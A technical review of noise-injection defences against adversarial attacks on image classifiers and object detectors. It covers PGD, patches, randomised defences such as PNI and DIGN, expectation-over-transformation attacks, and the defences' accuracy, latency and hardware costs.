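# Noise-injection defences against adversarial attacks in computer vision, and what they cost in speed and power

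## Adversarial attacks on vision models and the idea of defending with noise

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice yet still make the model mislabel an image it would otherwise label correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Noise-injection defences add randomness somewhere between the camera and the final output, such as in the pixels, the numbers inside the network or the chip's arithmetic. The attacker has usually fitted the change to one exact computation, so these defences are meant to make the attack less reliable by varying that computation slightly each time.

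Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that belongs to the same class y as the original image x and lies within a distance ε of it, but that the classifier gives a label other than y. The meaning of ε, the perturbation budget, depends on how distance is measured. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. A common L∞ budget is 8/255. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten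 classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.7.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. NIST's definition includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows what defence is in place and designs the attack around it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall between the two, and those who know the network but not about the noise are especially relevant to noise defences. Sharad and colleagues point out that computing adversarial examples on the undefended network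 and then trying them on the defended one is a grey-box test, even if the attack method needs full access to the weights.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ on image x moves away from the right label y. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large, using the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives for every pixel the direction that raises the loss. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of full size, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). PGD takes many smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

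xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π brings the result back to the nearest image inside the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. In a typical setting, which Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, used, ε is 8/255, α is 2/255 and the attack runs for 20 steps. Four steps in a constant direction already reach the edge of the budget, so most of the run goes into correcting course as the gradient changes.

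PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD examples, which is called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks in their tests and 64% against examples made to fool other networks. PGD has since become the standard attack for benchmarking defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

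### Patches and object detectors

PGD in this form spreads a small change over the whole image. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers only one region, where the attacker can use any colours. Someone can print the patch and carry it past a camera. The survey *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) excludes patches because they follow a different threat model.

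To make a patch, an attacker pastes a trial pattern into many images, rotating and rescaling it, and adjusts its pixels to damage the model's output on average. Zheng, Sun and colleagues built 94 patches in roughly this way for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). They note that denoising and rescaling the image work against faint image-wide changes but do less against patches, because nothing limits a patch's contrast. Added noise would probably have the same difficulty, since a pattern that still works after being rotated, rescaled and printed is unlikely to fail when each pixel shifts by a few brightness levels.

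Patches mostly target object detectors, which return a list of objects rather than a single label. Each entry has a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. Internally, detectors predict far more boxes than there are objects. The first version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted several boxes for every cell, so one pedestrian could easily get half a dozen overlapping boxes.

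Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It picks the box with the highest score and compares every other box with it by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. NMS deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a chosen threshold, since the two presumably show the same object. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

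An attacker can target several parts of this pipeline. A perturbation can change the class label, shift a box, lower a box's confidence until the detector misses the object, or flood NMS with spurious boxes. The survey describes one attack that floods NMS, Daedalus, which shrinks the boxes until they hardly overlap, so that NMS keeps nearly all of them and the false positive rate reaches 99%. Related attacks flood NMS mainly to slow the detector down.

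Patch attacks are meant either to hide an object from a detector or to make it report one that isn't there. Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which combines the share of true objects found with the share of detections that are correct, over all confidence thresholds. AP@0.5 counts a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Zheng and colleagues tested eleven undefended detectors against hiding attacks and measured an average AP@0.5 for people of about 31%. Scores ranged from 65% for YOLOv7 to under 5% for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based design.

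### Three ways noise might help

PGD needs a gradient at every step. If the network draws fresh random numbers on each forward pass (one run of an input through the network), the gradient belongs to that draw and may point in a different direction on the next. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) gives this as the common rationale for adding randomness to inputs, intermediate features and weights. However, adding noise can change the gradient's direction only slightly. Ye and colleagues compared gradients for the same image under different noise draws and found that they stayed fairly well aligned in a network with only input noise added. The gradients became nearly perpendicular only after the researchers had trained small extra modules inside the network under noise. An attacker can also average the gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

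The defender has a second advantage even if the attacker estimates the average gradient perfectly. The attacker must choose a perturbation before the defender draws the noise, and so never knows exactly which version of the model will process the image. Ye and colleagues quantify this advantage in terms of g, the gradient under one noise draw. To a first approximation, an attacker with L∞ budget ε who must use the same perturbation for every draw can raise the expected loss by ε‖E[g]‖₁, where E is the average over draws and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. An attacker who could see each draw first could raise it by εE[‖g‖₁], which is never smaller and is much larger when the gradients from different draws point in very different directions. The advantage disappears if the attacker can predict the random numbers, so Sharad and colleagues insist on seeding the generator with a secret, high-entropy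 key.

In their experiments on three randomised defences, randomness helped against black-box and grey-box attackers with little loss of accuracy. White-box attacks designed for each defence defeated all three, although with more noise the attacker needed more iterations or larger changes to the image.

The remaining idea is that random noise may push an attacked image back out of the region that the network misclassifies. This would work very well if the region were a small, isolated pocket. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial examples do not lie in such pockets, contrary to what early work suggested. Around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is close. The distance to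 the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary mostly stayed close between them, so the misclassified region is large. Noise can still help because many attacks stop just after crossing the boundary.

### The linear case

How much that is worth can be worked out exactly for the simplest classifier, one with two classes and a flat boundary. Let m be the signed distance from the image to the boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Noise parallel to the boundary changes nothing. The component at right angles to it is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the answer is correct whenever m + σZ > 0, with Z a standard normal variable. Hence

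P(correct) = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

With σ = 0.25, the probability of classifying a clean image at m = 1 correctly is Φ(4), or more than 99.99%. If an attack crosses the boundary by 0.05, the probability falls to Φ(−0.2), or about 42%, whereas the noiseless classifier would always be wrong. If the attack crosses by 0.5, the probability is Φ(−2), or about 2%. The noise therefore weakens an attack that stops just past the boundary, but an attacker who knows about the noise can counter it by using more of the budget to go further.

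The formula is symmetric, so the 42% gained on the wrong side of the boundary is matched by an equal loss on the correct side. Without noise, the classifier is always right about an image 0.05 on the correct side, but with noise it is right only 58% of the time. Noise makes the probability of a correct classification change gradually across the boundary instead of abruptly.

When the boundary is flat, taking a majority vote over many noisy copies works less well against a successful attack than classifying a single copy. A copy has a better than even chance of being classified correctly only if m is positive, so with enough copies the vote gives the same answer as the noiseless classifier. For the attack that crosses by 0.05, a single copy is classified correctly 42% of the time, a vote of 11 copies is correct about 29% of the time, and a vote of 101 copies about 5%. Cohen and colleagues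 prove that, in the limit of many copies, the majority vote of a linear classifier under Gaussian noise is identical to the original classifier.

Real networks are not linear, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a linear model was surprisingly good at predicting the distance to a network's nearest error from its error rate in noise. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error must be only 0.23 from the clean image, even though a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away. For most test images, in several networks, the nearest error that PGD found was at about the predicted distance. The match is looser for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the linear model predicted an error of a particular class at distance 0.246 and PGD found one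 at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

### Where the boundary curves

A vote can correct an attacked image only if the boundary curves around that image, so that most random pushes land on the correct side. Under a second-order approximation, slight curvature is enough. Let K be the sum of the boundary's curvatures over all the directions along it, positive where it wraps around the attacked image. Random movement along the boundary then shifts the effective margin from m to about m + σ²K/2. With σ = 0.25 and m = −0.05, the correct answer becomes the more likely one once K exceeds 1.6, which is an average curvature of only about 0.0005 over the 3,071 directions available on CIFAR-10. The approximation may be inaccurate here, because noise of this strength moves the image by almost 14 in total, far from the point where the curvature is measured.

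Measurements suggest that the decision boundary bends the right way in ordinary networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, examined the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was almost flat in most directions and tended to bend away from the clean image in the rest, so it wraps around an image just across the boundary. They used this curvature to build a test for attacked images. Using curvature alone, they recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed ImageNet images on one network, 88% on a second and 74% on a third. These images came from an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. When they enlarged the perturbations up to fivefold, the test became less accurate at telling attacked images from clean ones. They computed curvature directly rather than running noisy copies through the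 network, so the result supports the geometric idea but does not test a noise defence.

Paiton and colleagues found the same outward bend in the boundary of ordinarily trained networks, and found that adversarial training flattens it. Noise should therefore help least in networks that have already been adversarially trained. A result from Ye and colleagues fits this prediction. When they added test-time noise to a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained without noise, robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 39.0%. The two measurements used slightly different attack suites, but the difference is hardly enough to turn a real benefit into an eight-point loss.

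### Why more noise lowers clean accuracy

In the linear formula, Φ(m/σ) is the chance that a single noisy pass classifies the image correctly. The table shows how this chance changes as σ grows.

| Image | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, m = 1 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Clean, m = 0.25 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| Attacked, m = −0.05 | 30.9% | 42.1% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
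| Attacked, m = −0.5 | <0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

Every entry moves towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy on attacked images rises towards 50% but never passes it, while accuracy on clean images falls towards it, soonest for images near the decision boundary. The overall loss of accuracy therefore depends on how many clean images lie near the boundary, and a difficult data set has many of them.

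In the linear model, a majority vote would restore the clean accuracy. On real images it recovers less of it, because strong noise also destroys the detail that distinguishes one class from another. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the voting classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. When Sharad and colleagues raised the noise, accuracy on their ten-class data sets fell towards 10%, again the level of guessing.

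Roughly the same reasoning applies to each candidate box in a detector, with the confidence threshold as the boundary. Noise may restore the detection of a pedestrian whose score an attack has pushed just below the threshold, but it may also make the detector miss a real pedestrian whose score was just above it.

### Measuring the cost in time and hardware

Besides reducing accuracy, a defence can slow the system and increase its power use, by amounts that depend on the hardware. Latency is the time from an image's arrival to the finished output, usually measured in milliseconds. Frames per second (fps) is the number of images the system completes each second. If the system handles one image at a time, the two are inverses, so a camera running at 30 fps allows about 33 milliseconds per image. Processing images in batches can raise the frame rate but make each image wait longer, so latency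 is especially important for a vehicle that has to brake.

Energy per frame is average power multiplied by the time per frame. A board that draws 10 watts at 25 fps uses 0.4 joules per image. A defence can increase energy per frame without slowing the network, for instance if a separate circuit generates the random numbers while the network runs. Memory use includes weights, intermediate values and any stored noise. Chip area, measured in square millimetres or logic gates, matters for defences that need new circuitry, which a buyer of finished boards cannot add.

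Overhead is the extra amount of any of these relative to the undefended model, and should be reported with that baseline. An extra 5 milliseconds is a 50% overhead on a network that takes 10 milliseconds, but 5% on one that takes 100. Among the patch defences that Zheng and colleagues timed, PAD, one of the more effective, took about 30 seconds per image. The fastest, SAC, took 44 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 33 milliseconds between frames from a 30 fps camera.

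## Adding noise to the input and inside the network

Software can add noise to a vision network in three places: the image, the activations (the values that one layer passes to the next) and the weights. Adding noise to the image takes a few lines of code and works with a finished network, whereas adding it to the activations or weights requires new operations inside the network and usually another round of training. Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2023. Attackers have since defeated several of them by averaging over the noise, but newer defences still reuse parts of them.

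### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ImageNet classifiers that take 299 × 299-pixel images. The first step resizes the image to a random size between 299 × 299 and 330 × 330. The second places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image of side r fits into the frame in (332 − r)² positions, so sizes from 299 to 330 give 12,528 combinations of size and position. The method requires no training, and Xie and colleagues applied it to four public networks without changing their weights.

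The test used 5,000 images that all four networks already classified correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100%. The random steps lowered it to between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. The gain under attack depended heavily on the kind of attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small L2 change that fools the network, accuracy on Inception-v3 rose from 0% to 96.9% when the attacker ignored the random steps. Against the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 10 brightness levels, accuracy rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

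Smallest-change attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo them, while a one-step attack uses the full change it is allowed and often lands well past the boundary. Enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels a side brought accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack to 97.8%. Against DeepFool, another smallest-change attack, random brightness changes gave 79.4% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for resizing and padding.

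Xie and colleagues argued that no attacker could cover all 12,528 patterns, so they had an informed attacker try to fool the model under a fixed set of 21 at once. On 500 images, Inception-v3's accuracy fell to 62.9% against Carlini–Wagner. Against the one-step attack it fell to 32.8%, hardly better than the 30.4% average on the 21 patterns the attacker had used. An attacker evidently needs only a representative sample of patterns, and later attacks exploited this by drawing new patterns at every step.

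Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second of 107 entries in a 2017 competition, scoring 0.924 against 0.773 for adversarial training alone. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image, which takes 30 forward passes. For a single pass, Xie and colleagues report almost no increase in running time. However, the padded image has 23% more pixels than the original, and a convolutional layer's arithmetic grows with the number of pixels, so the network should need roughly 23% more of it.

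The simplest input defence adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. Developers often retrain the network on noisy images to recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise. Retraining changes the values of the weights but not the operations, their order or the shapes of the data, so software that runs the original network can also run the retrained one.

### Noise between the layers

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a noise layer, which replaces its input x with x + ε, where ε is fresh random noise on every pass. The layer was meant to save storage. A group of different networks is harder to fool than one, but a hundred copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, would take up 24 GB. A network with noise layers behaves slightly differently on every pass, so a single set of weights provides an unlimited number of variants.

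The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes how to train and run a network with noise layers. Each training step draws new Gaussian noise for every noise layer, computes the gradient through the noisy network, and updates the weights but not the noise level σ. At test time the defender runs the image through the network several times, adds up the probabilities for each class, and picks the class with the largest total, so the computation grows with the number of passes.

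Stochastic activation pruning, a method from 2018, randomly selects which activations to keep. For each layer, it makes r random draws with replacement, and an activation's probability p of being picked in each draw is its share of the layer's total magnitude. It zeroes the activations that are never drawn and divides each of the others by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, which keeps the average the same. With 100 draws, an activation that holds 1% of the total is kept 63% of the time and grows by a factor of about 1.6. One that holds 0.1% is kept less than 10% of the time but grows more than tenfold. Large activations therefore pass through nearly unchanged, while small ones become very noisy. Ye and colleagues note that this method needs no retraining, which is unusual for noise inside a network.

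A designer who uses a fixed noise level has to find a good value by trial and error. Learn2Perturb, from 2020, instead trains the level of Gaussian noise added to the activations, alternating between updating the noise and updating the network. It extends an earlier method that usually adds noise to the weights.

### Noise on the weights

That method is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*. Let v₁, …, v_N be the values in one array of weights and μ their mean. On each pass the network uses noisy values instead:

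ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α·ηᵢ, with ηᵢ ~ N(0, σ²) and σ² = (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − μ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights, so α is a relative noise level. If α is 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights. The noise grows with the weights, so scaling them all up would not make it negligible. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives the default as one α for each array of weights. Each channel or element can instead have its own. The same formula works for inputs and activations.

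Training sets α by ordinary gradient descent. Once the random numbers for a pass are known, ṽ is a simple function of α, and with σ held constant the chain rule gives

∂L/∂α = Σ ηᵢ · ∂L/∂ṽᵢ

The optimiser updates α together with the weights. Training on clean images alone would tend to push α towards zero, since noise mostly makes a correct answer less likely. Rakin and colleagues therefore add adversarial training, so that α and the weights adjust to lower the loss on attacked images.

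However, adversarial training does not always stop the noise from shrinking to almost nothing. The defence in Ma, Dong and Xu's *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023) multiplies each activation entering a convolutional layer by its own random multiplier, which the paper calls a weight. The multiplier is W = μ + σδ, where δ is a standard normal variable and μ and σ are learned in training. Without a constraint on σ, training shrank it almost to zero at most positions, so the multipliers became practically fixed. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, then had 54.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 69.5% when the sum of all the σ values had a lower bound.

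The lower bound comes from the condition that gradients under two different noise draws should seldom point the same way. An upper bound, about 2.4 times as high, protects clean accuracy. Fixing σ at the lower bound gave 67.8%, so most of the gain came from having enough noise, and training σ added less than two points. Learn2Perturb instead counters shrinking noise with an extra loss term that favours stronger noise.

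The position of the random weights mattered more than training σ. The weights worked best in front of the first convolutional layer. When Ma and colleagues put them on the layer's filters instead, clean accuracy fell from 83.7% to 68.1%, and accuracy against PGD fell from 69.3% to 55.3%.

### Reported accuracy

Published results for these methods come from different networks and attacks, but later retests allow a rough comparison. In *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons*, Liu, Gagnon and colleagues (2024) retested the noise layer, including a variant that multiplies by the noise instead of adding it. In *SINAI*, Liu, Hou and colleagues retested PNI and Learn2Perturb, but reported their clean accuracy only as points on a graph. Both papers come from the same group, which was promoting its own defence and may not have tuned the older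 methods as well as possible.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All the models were trained adversarially, and the attacks have an L∞ limit of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks that includes an improved form of PGD.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.7% | 52.5% | 48.9% | Liu, Gagnon and colleagues |
| Noise layer, additive | 81.2% | 56.5% | 61.2% | Liu, Gagnon and colleagues |
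| Noise layer, multiplicative | 83.2% | 59.4% | 62.5% | Liu, Gagnon and colleagues |
| Learn2Perturb | – | 53.6% | 63.6% | Liu, Hou and colleagues |
| PNI | – | 53.4% | 51.0% | Liu, Hou and colleagues |
| Random weight sampling | 83.7% | 69.5% | 73.6% | Ma and colleagues |

The last two columns give reason for caution about the noise defences' scores. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as plain PGD, and it does for the network without noise. But both versions of the noise layer, Learn2Perturb and random weight sampling all score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Random weight sampling also scores lower against the one-step attack, at 66.5%, than against 20-step PGD. The stronger attacks probably do less damage because the randomness interferes with them.

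The test procedure of Ma and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their attacker used one set of random weights for every PGD step, and the defender then drew a new set, so the attacker optimised the image against a network that would never process it. Accuracy stayed near 69% when they raised the number of steps from 10 to 100, which is consistent with the extra steps only fitting the image more closely to the first set of weights. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore best read as upper limits.

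### Why internal noise changes the model

Adding noise to the pixels leaves the network itself unchanged. Methods that add noise inside the network need extra operations that draw random numbers in the middle of a pass, and software that converts networks for embedded boards often handles these operations badly. PNI must also build a noisy copy of each weight array before using it. For a ResNet-18, this requires about 11 million random numbers per pass, compared with 3,072 for adding noise to a CIFAR-10 image.

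Most of these methods also need retraining. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a slight increase in test-time noise, to σ = 0.02, reduced a network to random guessing. Training with noise restored clean accuracy. Raising the noise to as much as 0.07 then increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Networks can tolerate more noise on their inputs, with a σ of 0.1 or higher, but high robustness in these experiments required noise in all the layers, and such noise presumably builds up from one layer to the next.

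Normalisation makes the problem worse. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which records each channel's mean and variance during training. In use, it subtracts the stored mean and divides by the square root of the stored variance. Suppose that a channel computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w, and that this sum had variance s² in training. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on every input adds σ²‖w‖² to the variance. After normalisation the channel's variance is then

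1 + σ²‖w‖²/s²

instead of 1. If the noise contributes half as much variance as the signal, the values come out about 22% too spread out.

The noise also shifts the mean, even though it averages zero. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative values with zero, so when its input is 0 it removes the downward half of the noise and keeps the upward half. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average output rises from 0 to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The next normalisation layer then subtracts an outdated mean, and the error carries into later layers. Recomputing the statistics on training images with the noise switched on removes this mismatch, but it also ties the model to that noise level, because turning the noise off makes the stored statistics wrong again.

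### Perturbing only the activations that matter little

Liu, Hou and colleagues object to uniform noise, saying it consistently lowers clean accuracy. The reruns do not fully support this, since multiplicative noise layers scored higher on clean images than the network without noise. The observation behind their own method is more convincing. When they added noise to the largest activations of a ResNet-18 first, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had dropped by about 3 points once 20% of activations were noisy. When they started with the smallest, accuracy held until about 90% were noisy.

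The method that Liu, Gagnon and colleagues built on this idea also saves computation. A layer normally computes z = Wx + b. Their version first computes a cheap estimate,

z̃ = W̃Px + b̃

where P is a random matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1, up to a constant factor. Multiplying by P needs only additions and subtractions, two thirds of its entries are zero, and it compresses x into far fewer values. The weights W̃ take only 4 bits each, and training adjusts them so that z̃ comes close to z. The layer then ranks its outputs by the estimate and computes only the top 10% exactly. For the other 90% it keeps the estimates, and their errors serve as the noise.

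On CIFAR-10, this ResNet-18 reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% accuracy against 20-step PGD, compared with 81.7% and 52.5% for adversarial training alone. Bit operations, which measure arithmetic weighted by the precision of the numbers, fell by 82.6%. When 99% of the activations were estimated, accuracy against PGD rose to 74.6% and clean accuracy fell to 79.5%.

This defence is probably not random, because the matrix P stays constant after its first draw. The same image should therefore produce the same errors on every pass, and the attacker does not have to commit to a perturbation before a new draw. Liu, Hou and colleagues averaged the attack over ten passes, and accuracy was practically unchanged at 67.8%. They took this as evidence that averaging does not help the attacker, but averaging ten identical passes would also change nothing. Accuracy also hardly moved for their ordinary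 adversarially trained network, which has no noise.

Part of the gain may come instead from the selection step, which switches an activation abruptly between two formulas and gives the attacker no useful gradient for the switch. The adaptive tests give some reason to suspect this. An attack that also tried to widen the gap between noisy and noiseless activations cut accuracy from 67.3% to 56.2%, less than 4 points above plain adversarial training. For a more regular version, which approximates exactly seven of every eight activations, the advantage was 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

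The regular version is designed to suit hardware. An ordinary processor gains little from skipping scattered activations, because it still has to fetch the weights in an irregular order. Liu, Hou and colleagues therefore designed an accelerator with a unit that picks out the important activations as the estimates arrive, and arithmetic circuits that switch between 16-bit, 4-bit and add-or-subtract operations. They report that the accelerator runs a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, 7.8 times as fast as a plain core and is 5.56 times as energy-efficient.

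These figures come from simulation and modelling, not from measurements on a chip. The speeds come from a simulator that counts clock cycles, and the power and area come from a circuit design in an old 45-nanometre process, together with a memory model. The plain core doesn't support skipping work or low precision, so adding those features would probably give much of the speed-up even without the defence. The faster design needs 28% more area than the plain core and draws 53% more power while running.

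The savings shrink on harder images. On ImageNet, only half of ResNet-50's activations could be estimated before clean accuracy dropped noticeably. With half estimated, accuracy against 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 was 47.2%, compared with 39.8% for adversarial training alone, and the simulated speed-up was 1.8×.

### Shaping the noise to match an attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues changed the direction of the noise instead of choosing which activations receive it. They took a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, ran clean and attacked versions of the training images through it, and recorded how the activations of one layer differed. From these differences they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each activation varies and which ones vary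 together. They added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, so the noise is strongest in the directions in which attacks push the activations. They then froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images for ten epochs.

The shape of the noise made a large difference when average strength was held equal. Against AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, with ε = 0.16 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, accuracy was 33% with the full covariance, 8% when each activation kept its own variance but varied independently, 4% with equal noise everywhere, and 0% without noise. The covariance can also be computed without an attack. When Preble and colleagues computed it from images with added Gaussian noise, accuracy against AutoPGD was slightly lower for weak attacks and slightly higher for strong ones.

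Adversarial training still did better in their own comparison, with 74% against 57% under PGD at ε = 0.1, and the stronger noise settings reduced clean accuracy. Layer size is also a practical limit, because the software draws correlated noise by multiplying a list of independent random numbers by a triangular matrix. For a layer with 10,000 activations, that matrix has about 50 million entries, or 200 MB at four bytes each, and early layers in object detectors are often far larger. In a test with a vision transformer, Preble and colleagues kept the matrix small by averaging over image positions before computing the covariance.

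### DIGN: input noise with trained internal modules

DIGN (Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes back to adding Gaussian noise to the input, but also adapts the inside of the network to that noise. The method freezes all the weights and normalisation statistics of an adversarially trained network, then inserts small modules before the activation functions, one for each of 3,600 channels. Each module has 97 trainable parameters and turns one number into another, without mixing channels or image positions. The modules add about 6% to the parameter count. They initially output zero, which leaves the network unchanged before training. Training adjusts only the modules, using noisy images with σ = 0.1 and adversarial examples computed from gradients averaged over four noise draws.

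After training, Ye and colleagues add a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving sharp edges. The filter runs 50 times on the noisy image before the image enters the network. The next table compares the complete system with adversarial training of the same network, WRN-28-4. In the AutoAttack results for DIGN, the attacks averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws, or 10 on Tiny-ImageNet.

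| Dataset | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack | DIGN: clean | DIGN: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 47.0% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.7% | 23.2% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.6% | 15.4% | 42.3% | 35.5% |

AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than PGD, which leaves it at 79.6% on CIFAR-10, so these results lack the warning sign seen in the older ones. The order of training seems to be essential. When Ye and colleagues trained the whole network, modules and noise together from scratch, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.0%. With the frozen network but without the filter, it was 70.0%. Switching off the noise in that version reduced accuracy to 37.4%, so the modules give no protection by themselves.

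It is still unclear whether the attacks averaged enough draws. The mean squared error of an averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the number of draws, but it starts out much larger when the gradients point in very different directions. Without the filter, the mean cosine between DIGN's gradients under two draws was about 0.001, compared with 0.43 for the network with noise alone. If the gradients have similar lengths, the attacker needs about 1,000 draws per step before the average gradient stands out from the sampling error, compared with one or two for noise alone. Ye and colleagues used at most 30. An attack of many steps also does some averaging across steps, so 1,000 is probably an overestimate, but it is far more than 30.

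In their measurements without the filter, accuracy against PGD fell from 74.9% to 68.7% as the number of draws rose from 5 to 30, and was still falling at 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% and levelled off. Square, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, left accuracy at 75.7% after up to 5,000 score queries per image, each averaged over 20 passes. The Square result is better evidence than a flat curve, though a gradient attack with several hundred draws would be a more direct test.

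DIGN needs only one forward pass per image. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, time per CIFAR-10 image rose from 1.04 to 1.36 milliseconds, a 31% overhead that includes the noise and all 50 filter passes. The overhead could be considerably higher for larger images, because the filter's work grows with the number of pixels, and a 640 × 640 detector input has 400 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

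## How attackers average the noise away

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging of gradients over many noise draws, fits inside an ordinary PGD attack. At each step, the attacker:

1. draws K new sets of random numbers from the distribution that the defence uses;
2. runs the current image through the network once with each set and computes the gradient of the loss each time;
3. averages the K gradients;
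4. takes one PGD step along the average, then starts again with new draws.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

∇E[L] = E[∇L] ≈ (1/K) Σ ∇Lₖ

and the attack raises the expected loss over all the draws the defender might make. The attacker has to know the distribution of the noise, but not the numbers that the defender will actually draw.

### How many draws an attack needs

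Under an L∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. Suppose the mean of one of these gradients over many noise draws is 0.2 times its standard deviation, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2. Averaging K draws leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √K, so if the errors are roughly Gaussian, the average has the right sign with probability Φ(0.2√K). The table compares this with the probability for a ratio of 0.02.

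| Draws per step | Sign right, ratio 0.2 | Sign right, ratio 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 51% |
| 25 | 84% | 54% |
| 100 | 98% | 58% |
| 2,500 | >99.9% | 84% |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | 98% |

A wrong sign cancels the effect of a right one, so if all pixel values mattered equally and had a ratio of 0.2, a step based on one draw would achieve only 16% of the possible increase in expected loss. A step based on 25 draws would achieve 68%, and one based on 100 draws would achieve 95%.

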